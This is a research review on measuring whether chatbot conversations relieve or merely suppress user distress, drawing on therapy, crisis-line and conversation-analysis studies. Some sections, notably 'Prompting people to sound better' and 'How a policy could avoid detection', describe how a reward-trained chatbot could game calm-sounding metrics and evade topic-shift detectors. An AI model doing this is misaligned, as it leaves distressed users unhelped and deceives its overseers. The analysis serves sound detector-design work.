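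A good language model should interpret posts more accurately than a word counter, because it can recognize that "great, just great" may be a complaint. The result with human readers also suggests that posts contain some information about mood. But both studies checked their results against self-report, so they could not detect misery that a user hid in both her posts and her survey answers.

Anthropic's finding that people sounded slightly more positive by the end of their chats with Claude depends on the same link between words and feelings. According to eWeek, the sample was 131,484 emotional conversations out of 4.5 million, but a large sample can't make up for a weak link. eWeek wrote that users "often walk away feeling emotionally lighter". Miles McCain, a researcher at Anthropic, was more careful in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), where he said the company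 couldn't claim lasting emotional benefits. Researchers would learn more about whether users felt better by asking even a few hundred consenting users how they felt an hour later, and comparing their answers with the change in tone, than by analyzing another million chats.

If automatic scores are doubtful, a developer might pay people to read transcripts and mark the ones that look wrong. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, give some reason to doubt untrained readers. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and examined whether readers noticed when a reply endorsed the poster's view of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. In a subset of the replies, two clinically trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. Members of the public, voting by majority, caught 18 of them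 (60%). They did better when both trained raters saw no endorsement, agreeing with them in 86% of those cases.

Chi and colleagues suggest that endorsement could make distress escalate, but they didn't measure anyone's distress. Their readers judged single chatbot replies, so we can't tell from the study whether people would notice a user going quiet over several messages. The study does show that most readers can overlook a feature of a reply that matters to specialists. Readers also rated replies in the style of a friend and of a therapist as about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friendly ones contained more endorsement. Specialists' judgments aren't fully reliable either, since the two trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

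It is even harder to recognise the ways people keep distress out of their own awareness, which psychoanalysts call defence mechanisms. Denial is the most familiar. Two clinicians and two language models, ChatGPT and Gemini, separately looked for 12 defence mechanisms in the first two sessions of a psychoanalytic treatment from the 1980s. The clinicians agreed well with each other, but the models agreed poorly with the clinicians and with each other. The models tended to find more defences, and the clinicians accepted some of these when they later discussed the case under supervision. We can't judge how language models do in general from two sessions with one patient. Agreement between the clinicians also doesn't prove they were right about what the patient felt, since they were reading the same pages.

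### Following people after the chat

The most direct way to tell is to find out what happens to people after they log off. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue for this in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a paper on the mental health risks of chatbots. "We cannot reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript," they write, adding that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say the least. The second point comes from clinical experience, not new data, but it is consistent with the suicide research above.

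Morrin and colleagues propose asking people straight after a chat how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to carry on talking, then following their sleep that night and their behaviour afterwards. Their work is mainly concerned with delusions and suicidal crises, so some of the questions are about how certain people are of their beliefs. For suppressed distress, it would be more useful to ask whether the person still feels bad and whether there was anything they decided not to say. Someone might admit to holding something back even if they would rather not say what it was.

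Morrin and colleagues' larger proposal is for people to donate their transcripts, with consent, and for researchers to link them to health records, which could show hospital admissions, detentions under mental health law, changes of medication and episodes of self-harm. Researchers could then check whether users went quiet in the chats before a crisis, and how often users went quiet in the same way with no crisis afterwards. These records are very sensitive, and the team wants researchers to keep names separate from the data and work in secure, restricted systems.

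Health records would still miss the woman in the second midnight chat, who lay awake and went to work the next day. They would also miss people who hide their distress from both doctors and chatbots, unless it ended in an emergency. And people willing to hand over their private conversations may be more open than most, so the study could underrepresent the people who hold things back.

Records alone also can't show whether the chatbot's replies made anyone go quiet, but an experiment could. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised experiments that compare different chatbot settings. Suppose researchers randomly assigned volunteers with a real but manageable worry to a chatbot that asks about it or to one that moves quickly to advice. If both groups sounded equally calm by the end, but the advice group reported more distress the next morning and slept worse, that would be good evidence that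 the advice had quieted people without helping them as much as the questions did. The researchers could then check whether any signatures were more common in the advice group's transcripts.

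## What does a conversation look like when distress has eased?

When distress has eased, people can often say what they couldn't at the start, such as what hurt, what they needed, and what they will do next. In the first midnight chat, the user worked out where the two wrong figures came from and decided what to tell her manager. In the second, she only stopped complaining. Therapy researchers have described positive signs like these in detail, and they are better evidence of relief than silence is. Their absence is weak evidence that distress remains, because a person can feel better after a night's sleep without gaining any insight.

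### Distress that becomes more specific

In *Emotional processing in experiential therapy*, Pascual-Leone and Greenberg (2007) used video recordings of adults in therapy for depression and relationship problems to study how clients moved through distress in sessions that went well. Their model starts with global distress, in which the person is highly upset but can't say much about what the feeling means. A client might say, "I feel awful. Everything is going wrong." (The client statements here are invented.) Fear, shame and aggressive anger also come early in the model. A client feeling shame might say, "I'm so ashamed. They all saw it."

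The turning point comes when the person puts into words a harsh judgement of themselves and an unmet need: "I keep telling myself I'm useless. I needed somebody to stick up for me." After that, the client may reach one or more of the advanced states:

- Assertive anger: "He shouldn't have done that in front of everyone, and I'm going to tell him so."
- Self-soothing: "I got two numbers wrong. That doesn't make me a careless person."
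- Hurt and grief: "I thought he respected me. It's sad to find out that he doesn't."

Two of these three statements are unhappy. A program that scores only tone would rate "It's sad to find out that he doesn't" below "OK, I'm fine now," even though the sad sentence counts as progress in the model.

Pascual-Leone and Greenberg built the model from six examples and tested it on 34 clients. It predicted good effects within the session, and the emotions tended to emerge in the expected order. However, good effects within a session don't show how the clients felt the next day. Later studies have used stronger criteria. *Undoing Self‐Contempt in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Kramer, Grandjean and colleagues, 2026) reports that clients who reached the healthier emotions benefited more from treatment, across several diagnoses. Their progress was rarely steady, and they typically took two steps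 forward and one back.

A therapist who keeps asking about feelings will hear more about them, whether or not the client is getting better. Kramer and colleagues reduced this problem by testing people outside their therapy sessions. Fifty clients with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships, and 29 healthy people imagined a past failure, then criticized themselves aloud from one chair and answered from another. Raters watched videos of these dialogues recorded at the start of treatment and two months later.

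Self-contempt fell in both of the trial's treatment groups. Self-compassion and assertive anger became more common among the 27 clients whose treatment explicitly linked their emotions to events in their relationships, but not among the 23 who received usual care. So people can express less self-contempt without expressing anything healthier in its place. The groups were small, and Kramer and colleagues excluded 26 clients who completed only one dialogue and may have been doing worse. The raters could also see faces and hear voices, which a chat log doesn't contain.

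### Calm at both ends of the scale

William Stiles's assimilation model describes recovery over a longer period. In this model, a person at first keeps a painful experience apart from the rest of their life, then gradually comes to understand and live with it. *Fluctuation in the Assimilation of Problematic Experiences* (Basto, Stiles and colleagues, 2018) sets out the eight levels of the scale researchers use to track this process. The statements below are invented to show one person's progress through those levels.

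| Level | Typical feeling | Invented statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Warded off | Little distress, because avoidance is working | "Work's fine. Can you help me plan a holiday?" |
| 1. Unwanted thoughts | Strong negative feelings | "I don't want to think about that meeting." |
| 2. Vague awareness | Acute pain or panic | "I feel sick whenever he opens a file of mine, and I don't know why." |
| 3. Problem statement | Negative but manageable | "I fall apart when anyone in charge criticizes me." |
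| 4. Understanding | Mixed, sometimes with surprise | "He sounds just like my dad checking my homework." |
| 5. Working through | Optimistic | "I'm going to ask him to email his comments, so I can read them on my own first." |
| 6. Solution | Satisfied, proud | "I asked, he agreed, and I got through the whole list." |
| 7. Mastery | Neutral | "My new boss sent back a page of corrections and I fixed them. Can you help me plan a holiday?" |

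A person at level 0 and a person at level 7 may both sound relaxed and want to talk about something else. They differ in whether they can mention the problem without becoming upset. A chatbot can't tell them apart from the holiday question alone. Level 0 isn't necessarily suppression in this report's sense, since the person may have been avoiding the subject for years before the chat began.

Basto and colleagues applied the scale to Alice, a 26-year-old who had 16 sessions of therapy for depression. Two raters with about four months of training scored 554 passages from her transcripts. Her levels on the scale tended to rise over the treatment while her scores on a symptom questionnaire tended to fall, and her depression score dropped from 29 to 1. This fits the theory, but Alice is one client, whom the team chose from among those who had recovered, so her case can't show whether rising levels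 distinguish people who recover from people who don't.

Setbacks are also normal. Basto and colleagues cite research that found at least as many setbacks in successful therapies as in unsuccessful ones. The setbacks usually happened because the client had moved from a part of the problem they understood to a part they didn't. If a chat user has an insight and is upset again ten minutes later, she may have moved to a part she doesn't understand yet.

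### What happens to people's words

Both models depend on trained raters and, usually, many hours of therapy. A developer with a million short chats would want something a program can count.

Mazzer, Curll and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service*, analysed 6,618 chats with a crisis helpline. They divided each chat into thirds and counted words in the help-seeker's messages. One list, which they built with helpline staff and people who had been through crises, contained 137 distress terms such as "hard", "bad" and "down". These appeared 3.64 times on average in the first third of a chat and 1.70 times in the last, a fall of 0.79 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. Words related to suicide and words for suffering each fell by 0.49 standard deviations, and words for negative emotion by 0.39. Positive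 and optimistic words fell slightly too, by 0.15 and 0.07. Mazzer and colleagues suggest that people may start out hopeful because they have finally asked for help.

The researchers couldn't check their results against people's own reports of how they felt, because they had none, and they call for comparisons with self-reports. The distress and suicide figures are raw counts, which would fall if people wrote less while saying goodbye. The figures for suffering and negative emotion are based on the share of words and also fell, so shorter messages can't explain the whole change. But people who had given up on the conversation would have contributed to the same fall.

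*Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) studied 80,885 conversations with a text-message crisis service. Its criterion was each texter's answer when the service asked afterwards, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" Only 19.2% answered, and people who had been let down may have been less likely to reply.

Texters who felt better had talked more about the future, focused less on themselves and more on other people, and used a higher proportion of positive words than those who felt the same or worse. Both groups' language became more positive as the conversation went on, but the gap between them grew. At the very end, positive words jumped in both groups, and the difference in self-focus disappeared. Althoff and colleagues attribute this to politeness, since people thank a counsellor even when they feel no better. The closing message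 is therefore one of the least reliable places in a chat to look for relief.

They also tried to predict the texter's answer from the first 80% of a conversation. Given one texter who felt better and one who didn't, their best model would rank the two correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to be useful for comparing thousands of conversations, but not for judging any one of them. A version that used only the counsellor's messages reached 65%, which suggests that a suppression detector should look at the chatbot's replies as well as the user's.

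Word lists can't distinguish grief from panic, so in *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts*, Lalk, Targan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label emotions more finely. They trained it on German translations of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 28 categories of emotion, then applied it to what 124 patients said in 553 therapy sessions in Trier. A second program used the average emotions in each session to predict the patient's questionnaire scores. Its predictions correlated at 0.50 with symptom severity and at 0.20 with the patient's rating of the alliance, meaning how well patient and therapist got on and agreed about the work.

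The patients rated their symptoms before each session, so the correlation of 0.50 is good evidence that their words reflected the state they arrived in, but it doesn't show that anything eased during the session. They rated the alliance afterwards, and the words predicted those ratings much less well.

The emotion that mattered most for predicting symptoms was "approval", which covered statements of agreement and acceptance and went with milder symptoms. Positive emotions generally went with a better alliance, but approval was an exception. A patient who says "yes, that makes sense" may have accepted something difficult or may just be going along with the therapist. The model's labels also matched human labels only moderately well on its test comments (0.42, where 0 is chance), and less well for approval.

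### When people sound worse before they feel better

Both theories imply that people can sound worse for a while as they recover. Someone who has been avoiding a problem has to notice it before resolving it, and the next levels on Stiles's scale are the most painful. A steady fall in negative words may therefore be a worse sign than a rise followed by a fall.

Suppose two users each write 12 distress words, with none in the last quarter of their chats. One user's counts by quarter are 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the other's are 2, 7, 3 and 0. The first user may have calmed down steadily, or may have got a worse answer to each complaint. The second may have reached what was really bothering her.

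Some evidence suggests that a temporary rise in distress can be a good sign. Basto and colleagues cite a study of depressed patients in which some had a spike in symptoms while confronting painful material in therapy. Such uneven patterns predicted less depression at the end of treatment. But that study tracked symptom scores over a course of therapy with professional support, and a chat may last only ten minutes. When Mazzer and colleagues divided the helpline chats into shorter segments, negative language rose a little at the start and then fell. This could mean that people were opening up, or only that the chats began with greetings. An average over thousands of chats also can't show whether the people whose language followed this pattern felt any better.

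A rise and fall in distress words isn't enough to show that distress has eased, because the second midnight chat has one too. When the user says that she felt humiliated, she has reached shame in Pascual-Leone and Greenberg's terms, but after the chatbot's next reply she writes only, "I guess." If a user follows the painful sentence by saying what she needed, or by seeing the event differently, the fall is stronger evidence that her distress has eased.

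### Stepping back or switching off

Another proposed sign of recovery is psychological distance, which means seeing a troubling situation as separate from oneself. Nook, Hull and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic measures of psychological distance track symptom levels and treatment outcomes*, measured it by counting pronouns and verb tenses:

distance = ½ × (pronouns other than "I", "me" and "my" ÷ all pronouns + past and future verbs ÷ all verbs)

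"I feel sick" scores 0 because its only pronoun is "I" and its only verb is present tense. In "He criticized me and she defended me," two of the four pronouns refer to other people and both verbs are past tense, so the score is ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. The second sentence isn't obviously calmer than the first, but such differences might average out over many messages.

Nook and colleagues studied 6,229 clients of Talkspace, a service on which most of these clients exchanged text messages with a therapist. To measure symptoms, they used a pair of questionnaires on depression and anxiety that clients received about every three weeks. Clients' language became more distanced over the course of therapy. Clients with more distanced language had fewer symptoms, and individual clients also tended to have fewer symptoms when their language was more distanced than usual. The researchers found these patterns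 in about 3,700 of the clients and confirmed them in the other 2,500.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* (Abdou, Sahi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate the distance in each message from the larger group. Clients who were one standard deviation more distanced than others had symptoms about 0.21 standard deviations lower. Between different periods in the same client's therapy, the figure was only 0.06. A developer who wants to know whether a user feels better than she did an hour ago needs the comparison within one person, where the association is very weak. In *Using computerized text analysis to examine associations* (2021), changes in a client's use of "I" and emotion words from session to session were also only weakly related to changes in distress.

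Distance may be a sign of avoidance as well as recovery. Abdou and colleagues paraphrase a message from a client who sometimes feels "oddly detached" and seems to watch their own life from outside. It got one of the highest distance ratings among their examples. The client may have been reflecting calmly, but feeling cut off from oneself can also be a symptom. Cheerful messages about a concert and a day at the gym got low ratings because the writers were absorbed in what they had enjoyed. In the second midnight chat, the user might have written, "People get criticized. That's how offices are." She would have sounded distanced while still lying awake.

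It is also unclear whether distanced language predicts later improvement. In *Linguistic distancing predicts response* (2022), people who used more distanced language had larger falls in depression in the three months after a single online session. But in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, distance was weakly related to current depression (correlations of −0.16 and −0.11 in two samples) and didn't predict later depression after adjusting for current depression. Tone did predict later depression when human readers rated the tone. Vartiainen, Hull and Nook (2026), in *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes*, compared 13 ways of measuring tone in the Talkspace messages and found that more positive language came before improvements in symptoms. They averaged tone over periods of about three weeks, so we can infer little from their result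 about the end of a single chat.

### Prompting people to sound better

Rewarding a chatbot when users show these positive signs would be better than rewarding it when they stop complaining, but the chatbot could learn to ask for the signs directly. Suppose the second midnight chat had ended with the chatbot asking, "What's one thing you've learned tonight, and one thing you'll do tomorrow?" The user might have written, "Not to take it so personally. I'll try the breathing exercise again. Thanks." A program would detect an insight, a plan and an expression of gratitude even though her heart was still pounding.

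Subtler prompts could also raise a score. In the crisis conversations that Althoff and colleagues studied, texters were about 4 to 5% more likely to use words about the future, words about other people or positive words if the counsellor had just used the same kind. Althoff and colleagues see this as a way for counsellors to help people change their perspective. A policy could use it by filling its own replies with hopeful words. It could raise a distance score even faster by asking the user to describe the meeting as if it had happened to a friend.

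Such a request may be legitimate, because stepping back from a problem can help. In Abdou and colleagues' data, clients had fewer symptoms in periods when their therapists encouraged them to take a more distanced view (−0.16 on the same scale as the figures above). The therapists' own use of distanced language made no difference. The encouragement may have helped, or therapists may have offered more of it once clients were well enough to use it. The same request could help one user but teach another not to tell the chatbot how she feels.

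A detector could give less weight to words that the chatbot supplied. If the chatbot writes, "It sounds as though you needed someone to defend you," and the user answers "Yes," the insight came from the chatbot. In the first midnight chat, the chatbot asked only what the manager had said, and the user remembered the colleague's spreadsheet by herself. That kind of detail would be harder for a policy to supply. But the rule would also underrate a chatbot that guessed correctly, when the user was so relieved to be understood that she only needed to say "Yes."

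## Do abrupt topic shifts signal suppression?

An abrupt topic shift is weak evidence of suppression on its own. It matters who changed the subject, and whether the other speaker had finished with it. At least three different events can take a trouble out of a conversation or keep it out. Suppose that the user whose manager criticized her has been telling a chatbot about it:

- The user drops the subject. She writes, "Anyway, can you help me plan a holiday?"
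- The chatbot moves the subject. It asks whether she has any holidays coming up, and she answers.
- The user tries to return and the chatbot doesn't follow. She writes, "I keep thinking about that meeting," and it suggests three hotels.

A program that counts changes of subject would record one when the user asks about a holiday and another when the chatbot does. It might record none when she mentions the meeting and the chatbot replies with a list of hotels, because the conversation stays on holidays. Yet that exchange is the best evidence that she still had something to say. Therapy researchers treat some wandering from the subject as a sign that a client is pulling back, including avoidant storytelling, in which the client talks around a problem, but they can also see what the therapist did just before.

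### How people leave a trouble in ordinary talk

Some conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk turn by turn, have examined how people leave a subject. Yang (2019), in *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation*, reviews their work and examines recorded phone calls between relatives, friends and neighbours. Some topic shifts in these calls are disjunctive, meaning the new subject has no link to the old one. A speaker may mark the break with a word such as "anyway" or just ask about something else.

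Even a disjunctive shift often doesn't cut anyone off. In one call, a woman promises her mother that her daughter will make a cushion cover. They say a few words like "right" and "yes", pause for just over a second, and then the mother asks, "Are you teaching this week?" The question is unrelated, but both had finished talking about the cushion cover. Yang notes that disjunctive shifts usually come at points like this. A topic can also end because nobody takes it up, perhaps because the speakers aren't interested or might disagree. A detector would therefore need to take into account what came before the shift, since a sudden question about holidays is more worrying after a brush-off than after ten minutes of useful talk.

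People more often leave a subject in small steps than abruptly. In 1984, Gail Jefferson, a founder of conversation analysis, described five such steps in conversations that went from a trouble to a report of a good time. In Yang's summary, the person with the trouble sums it up and then mentions a side matter. The listener takes up the side matter, then says something that relates to both it and a new subject, and the conversation moves to the new subject.

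A chat could go the same way. The user writes that her week is ruined and that she'll be exhausted when her sister visits on Saturday. The chatbot asks when her sister arrives and remarks that visitors always take some planning, and soon they are choosing a restaurant. No message changed the subject abruptly, and the user herself took the first step away from her trouble by mentioning the visit.

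People also change topics in small steps when nothing is wrong. In another of Yang's calls, two friends discuss some chairs that arrived scuffed, which had upset the woman who bought them. One asks where she got them, and the other names the shop and mentions its manager. Soon they are talking about the manager's family, without either of them having closed one subject or announced another.

Changing the subject can even be part of dealing with the trouble. Yang recounts an example from the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff, in which a caller asks to borrow an airgun and the two speakers discuss at length which gun the caller wants and why before the owner agrees. They were settling the request throughout, even as the topic shifted. In the first midnight chat, the user works out what went wrong by turning from her manager to a colleague's spreadsheet. A program that compared the words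 in successive messages might flag that shift, even though it was the most useful moment in the conversation.

Listeners also have polite ways of closing a subject. Jefferson (1993), in *Caveat speaker*, examined how listeners can show attention to a speaker while moving to matters of their own. Before changing the subject, a listener might acknowledge what was said with a "yes", give a verdict such as "how lovely", or comment at more length. According to Yang, a long comment can exhaust a subject while seeming to develop it.

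A speaker can respond to the other person and move to an unrelated topic in a single turn. *The use of interlocking multi-unit turns in topic shifts* describes phone callers who do this, with an audible breath in between that discourages the other person from speaking. A chatbot doesn't need the breath, because it can put both parts in one message. For example, "That sounds really hard. Do you have anything nice planned for the weekend?" begins sympathetically, and a rater might well mark it as supportive.

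These studies describe how people leave a subject but don't establish how they felt afterward. They also don't provide a template for healthy conversation. Jefferson (1988), in *On the sequential organization of troubles talk in ordinary conversation*, found a recognizable sequence in the way people discuss their troubles. But the sequence was well formed in some conversations and distorted in others, and she called it only "vaguely orderly". A detector that treated every departure from it as a sign of harm would flag much normal talk.

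### Measuring who changes the subject

A measure has to take account of the reply to tell a successful change of subject from one that the other person ignored. Nguyen, Jung and colleagues (2024) devised such a measure, called redirection, in *Taking a turn for the better*. A message has a high redirection score if it tries to change the focus of the conversation and the reply goes along with it. They built it for therapists and patients, but the same calculation would work for a chatbot and a user.

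To score a chatbot's message, a language model estimates how likely the user's reply is in two situations. In one, the chatbot has sent the message that it actually sent. In the other, it has merely repeated its own previous message. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds:

redirection = log [ (P ÷ (1 − P)) ÷ (Q ÷ (1 − Q)) ]

P is the probability of the user's reply after the actual message, and Q is the probability of the same reply after the repeated one. Both also take into account what the user wrote just before. The repeated message represents a speaker who doesn't try to change direction. Nguyen and colleagues considered leaving the message out instead, but then the user would appear to be replying to herself, which would make almost any reply look improbable.

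Suppose the chatbot has given advice about sleep, and the user has written that sleep isn't really the problem. The chatbot then asks, "What did he say?" and she answers, "He called my report careless." Suppose also that the model assigns her answer a probability of 0.20 after the question and 0.02 after a repeat of the sleep advice. The odds are then 0.25 and about 0.0204. Their ratio is 12.25, and its natural logarithm is about 2.5, so the question redirected the conversation.

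If the chatbot had asked about her weekend instead, she might have written, "I keep thinking about that meeting." Suppose this answer has a probability of 0.05 after the weekend question and 0.10 after the chatbot repeats its sleep advice. The score is then about −0.75. It is negative because the chatbot tried to change the subject and she didn't go along.

Scoring the user's messages works the same way with the roles swapped. Each message's score depends on how much more likely the chatbot's reply is after that message than it would be if she had repeated herself. The score is high if she raises something new and the chatbot responds to it, and around zero if the chatbot gives the sort of advice it would have given anyway.

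Nguyen and colleagues compared redirection with three existing kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it estimates | Agreement with a human judge, out of 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Whether a message changes the focus and the reply goes along | 10 |
| Similarity difference | Whether the reply is closer in meaning to the new message than to the same speaker's previous one | 8 |
| Orientation | Whether a message aims to move the conversation forward or to address what came before | 5 |
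| Uptake | How far the reply answers or builds on the message | 4 |

Orientation reflects a speaker's attempt to redirect the conversation and uptake reflects the response, so either measure alone can miss whether the direction changed. In one exchange, a therapist asked whether a patient planned to talk first to their daughter or to the daughter's counsellor, and the patient answered that they would just ground her. Orientation was high because the therapist suggested a new direction, but redirection was low because the patient ignored the question. In another, a patient said they weren't used to having someone to vent to, and the therapist encouraged them to keep venting. Uptake was high, but the conversation continued in the same direction.

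The figures in the last column of the table come from a very small test. For each measure, the team selected ten pairs of excerpts, each built around the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring messages from one therapy. To protect patients' privacy, a team member judged the pairs, without knowing which measure had selected which pair. Ten out of ten is a good result, but it is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. Extreme examples are also the easiest to judge, and most messages fall between the extremes.

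Two larger checks are more reassuring. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the messages within each session, average redirection dropped from 6.40 to almost exactly zero, so the score depends on the order of the conversation. They also applied the measure to arguments before the US Supreme Court, where justices redirected lawyers more than lawyers redirected justices.

### The Talkspace results

Nguyen and colleagues applied the measure to text conversations from Talkspace. The messages weren't divided into sessions, so the team counted a new session after any gap longer than 100 times the median reply time in that therapy. They also discarded very short exchanges, many of which were about scheduling.

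In 3,764 therapies with at least ten sessions, patients and therapists both redirected the conversation less in the last five sessions than in the first five. Patients did a larger share of the redirecting in the later sessions, which suggests they gained control relative to their therapists. Nguyen and colleagues think early sessions involve more exploring, after which the pair settle on a few issues. A user who changes the subject less often than she did a month ago may therefore just have found what she wants to talk about.

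The comparison most relevant to suppression involves therapeutic relationships that failed. The team found 817 therapies of at least three sessions in which the patient cancelled or switched therapist and gave a reason that counted as dissatisfaction. They compared the first three sessions of each with the first three sessions of an equal number of therapies in which the patient had asked for neither.

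Patients in the failed relationships had an average redirection score of 6.06, against 6.91 in the comparison group (p = 0.018; a gap this large would be unusual if the groups didn't really differ). On a natural-log scale, the typical odds ratio was about 2.3 times as high in the comparison group. Neither therapists' redirection nor any of the three rival measures differed between the groups.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that therapists in the failed relationships were not accepting patients' attempts to change the subject. They argue against the possibility that these patients tried less often, because patients' orientation scores, which reflect attempts whether or not they succeed, showed no difference (p = 0.5).

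This is plausible, but orientation scores can miss an attempt. One patient was describing how easily they got attached to men, then added that it might be because their dad hadn't been around. The therapist responded by talking about upbringing. The remark scored high on redirection but low on orientation, presumably because it looks like a comment on what came before. People often raise a painful subject in passing like this, so equal orientation scores don't prove that both groups tried equally often.

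In these data, patients who left dissatisfied had made fewer successful topic shifts, so a detector that counts every shift as a warning sign could flag the wrong users. Suppose one user raises five new subjects and the chatbot follows her each time, while another tries five times and the chatbot follows her once. The detector would count five shifts for the first user and one for the second, and it would flag the first, although the second more closely resembles the dissatisfied patients.

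The outcome was stated dissatisfaction rather than hidden distress. Patients gave their reasons for leaving in a survey that their therapists couldn't see, which should have encouraged honesty, but someone can be fed up with a therapist and otherwise feel fine. Leaving is also an ambiguous outcome, and the reasons that counted even included "I just want to try someone new". A patient who was miserable, told nobody and stayed would have been in the comparison group, and Nguyen and colleagues say they don't regard the therapies in that group as necessarily successful.

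We also don't know whether being ignored made patients dissatisfied. Some patients may have had problems that made them both harder to follow and harder to help. A single result at p = 0.018 needs repeating on new data, and a difference between two averages doesn't show how well the score would sort individual patients. It would probably sort chatbot users less well, since a six-message chat gives far less to average than three therapy sessions. The measure also needs a reply, so it can't score the chatbot's last message before a user leaves, which may be why the user gave up.

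### How a policy could avoid detection

If a developer penalizes a chatbot for abrupt changes of subject but still rewards it when the user sounds calm, the chatbot could earn more reward by learning to leave painful subjects more gently.

One way would be to leave the topic in small steps, like the speakers Jefferson described. When the user mentions that she'll be exhausted for her sister's visit, the chatbot asks about her sister. The redirection score would probably be low because the formula accounts for the user's last message, and a reply about the sister she just mentioned is fairly likely even if the chatbot repeats itself. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, the score is only 0.54. The comparison also restarts with each message, so several small steps can take the conversation far from the original topic without any one of them scoring high.

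Figures of speech could make these steps even smoother. *Figurative Pivots* (Holt and Drew, 2005) describes how speakers use them to connect back to the last subject while making it possible to move to another. For example, "You've got a lot on your plate this week" could end the discussion of the manager and lead straight to a to-do list.

The rival measures would do no better at detecting a topic change made in small steps. Similarity difference, like redirection, uses only recent messages. Orientation would be high for both "When does your sister arrive?" and "What did he say?", and so would uptake if the user answers. Comparing the subject at the start of the chat with the subject at the end might catch the change, but it would also flag a user who had sorted out the problem with her manager and gone on to plan a holiday.

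A policy could also prompt the user to change the subject, for example by asking, "Is there something nicer you'd like to talk about?" She might reply that she is thinking of going to Portugal. A detector that looks for new subjects only in the chatbot's messages would miss this, because the user brought up Portugal. Redirection might catch it, because her reply, though improbable in either case, is much more likely after the invitation than after what the chatbot said before. If those probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0002, the invitation scores 3.9.

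Prompting would be harder to detect if the chatbot gave dull replies whenever the user mentioned her manager and lively ones whenever she mentioned anything else. If she eventually brought up Portugal uninvited and the chatbot responded enthusiastically, Nguyen and colleagues' measure would count this as a successful redirection by her, so a detector based on the Talkspace result would rate the chat as healthier than before.

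A developer could make this harder by scoring the user's attempts to discuss her trouble separately from everything else. If the chatbot follows her all eight times she mentions her holiday but neither time she mentions her manager, who is upsetting her, it scores eight out of ten overall but zero out of two on her trouble. Someone would have to decide which messages are about the trouble, and two attempts are too few to judge a single chat. Over thousands of chats, though, a policy that reliably follows users on every subject except their distress should stand out.

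Separate scoring would still miss a chatbot that stays on the subject but dismisses it. If a user writes that she felt humiliated and the chatbot replies that everybody feels humiliated at work sometimes, the reply clearly responds to what she said. She could get a high redirection score for raising the subject, even if the reply convinces her not to raise it again.

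## Does shrinking disclosure signal suppression?

Shrinking disclosure is weak evidence of suppression, because people also confide less once a problem is solved, once a chatbot has lost its novelty, or when they have work to do. The decline is more informative when a user says less about the subject that upset her but stays open about others, though even then she may simply have stopped being upset.

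Disclosure means revealing something about oneself. Social penetration theory, Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's 1973 account of how relationships develop, separates the breadth of disclosure (the range of subjects a person discusses) from its depth (how personal the disclosures are). Depth is also different from length. "I think I'm a fraud" is a deep disclosure in five words, while a user could write three paragraphs about her hobbies and her commute without revealing anything she would mind a stranger knowing.

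### Scoring four sessions

Researchers often sort what people reveal into facts, opinions and feelings. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a message reveals each kind and whether that disclosure is shallow or deep. A message is at level 1 if it reveals none of them, level 2 if everything it reveals is shallow, level 3 if exactly one kind is deep, and level 4 if two or more are.

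Suppose that the user from the second midnight chat returns to the chatbot once a week. The messages and ratings below are invented.

| Session | Message | Words | Facts | Opinions | Feelings | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "My manager called my report careless in front of everyone. I felt humiliated. I think I'm a fraud." | 18 | Shallow | Deep | Deep | 4 |
| 2 | "There's another meeting tomorrow and I feel sick about it. I'd rather he emailed his comments." | 16 | Shallow | Shallow | Deep | 3 |
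| 3 | "The meeting was fine. I prefer the short ones. I have a report due on Friday." | 16 | Shallow | Shallow | None | 2 |
| 4 | "Can you turn these notes into a two-page report, with a table of monthly sales at the top and the northern figures in an appendix?" | 25 | None | None | None | 1 |

Her disclosure level falls steadily, but her last message is the longest, so a detector that counted words would miss the change. We can't tell from the scores why her disclosure fell. She may have decided the chatbot was no help, or her manager may have apologized after the second session.

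Therapy researchers have a more demanding measure, the Experiencing Scale, on which trained raters place a client's speech at one of seven stages. At the lowest stage, the client describes events as though they had nothing to do with her. In the middle stages, she describes what her feelings are like for her, and at the highest, she uses them to reach a new understanding of herself. The user's first message would probably score around the middle, because she names her feelings without exploring them. A client can reveal something very private and still score modestly.

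Language models make such ratings easy to produce, but the instructions affect the scores. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of gratitude writing, has a model score feelings from 1 (none) to 3 (deep) and repeats each rating five times. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3 and tells the model to consider one message on its own. Under that rule, "It happened again today" would get a low score, even if the user had told the chatbot exactly what "it" was the week before. A user who no longer needs to explain herself could therefore appear to be holding back.

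### What comes before a disclosure

In *Empirical Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) looked at what therapists do just before clients open up. They used GPT-4o-mini to rate nearly 2,000 hours of transcribed therapy from 1,610 sessions with only 37 clients. The model rated each client turn for emotion and level of disclosure (general, medium or high). It rated therapist turns for empathy and exploration (questions that invite the client to say more), and it rated rapport over longer stretches.

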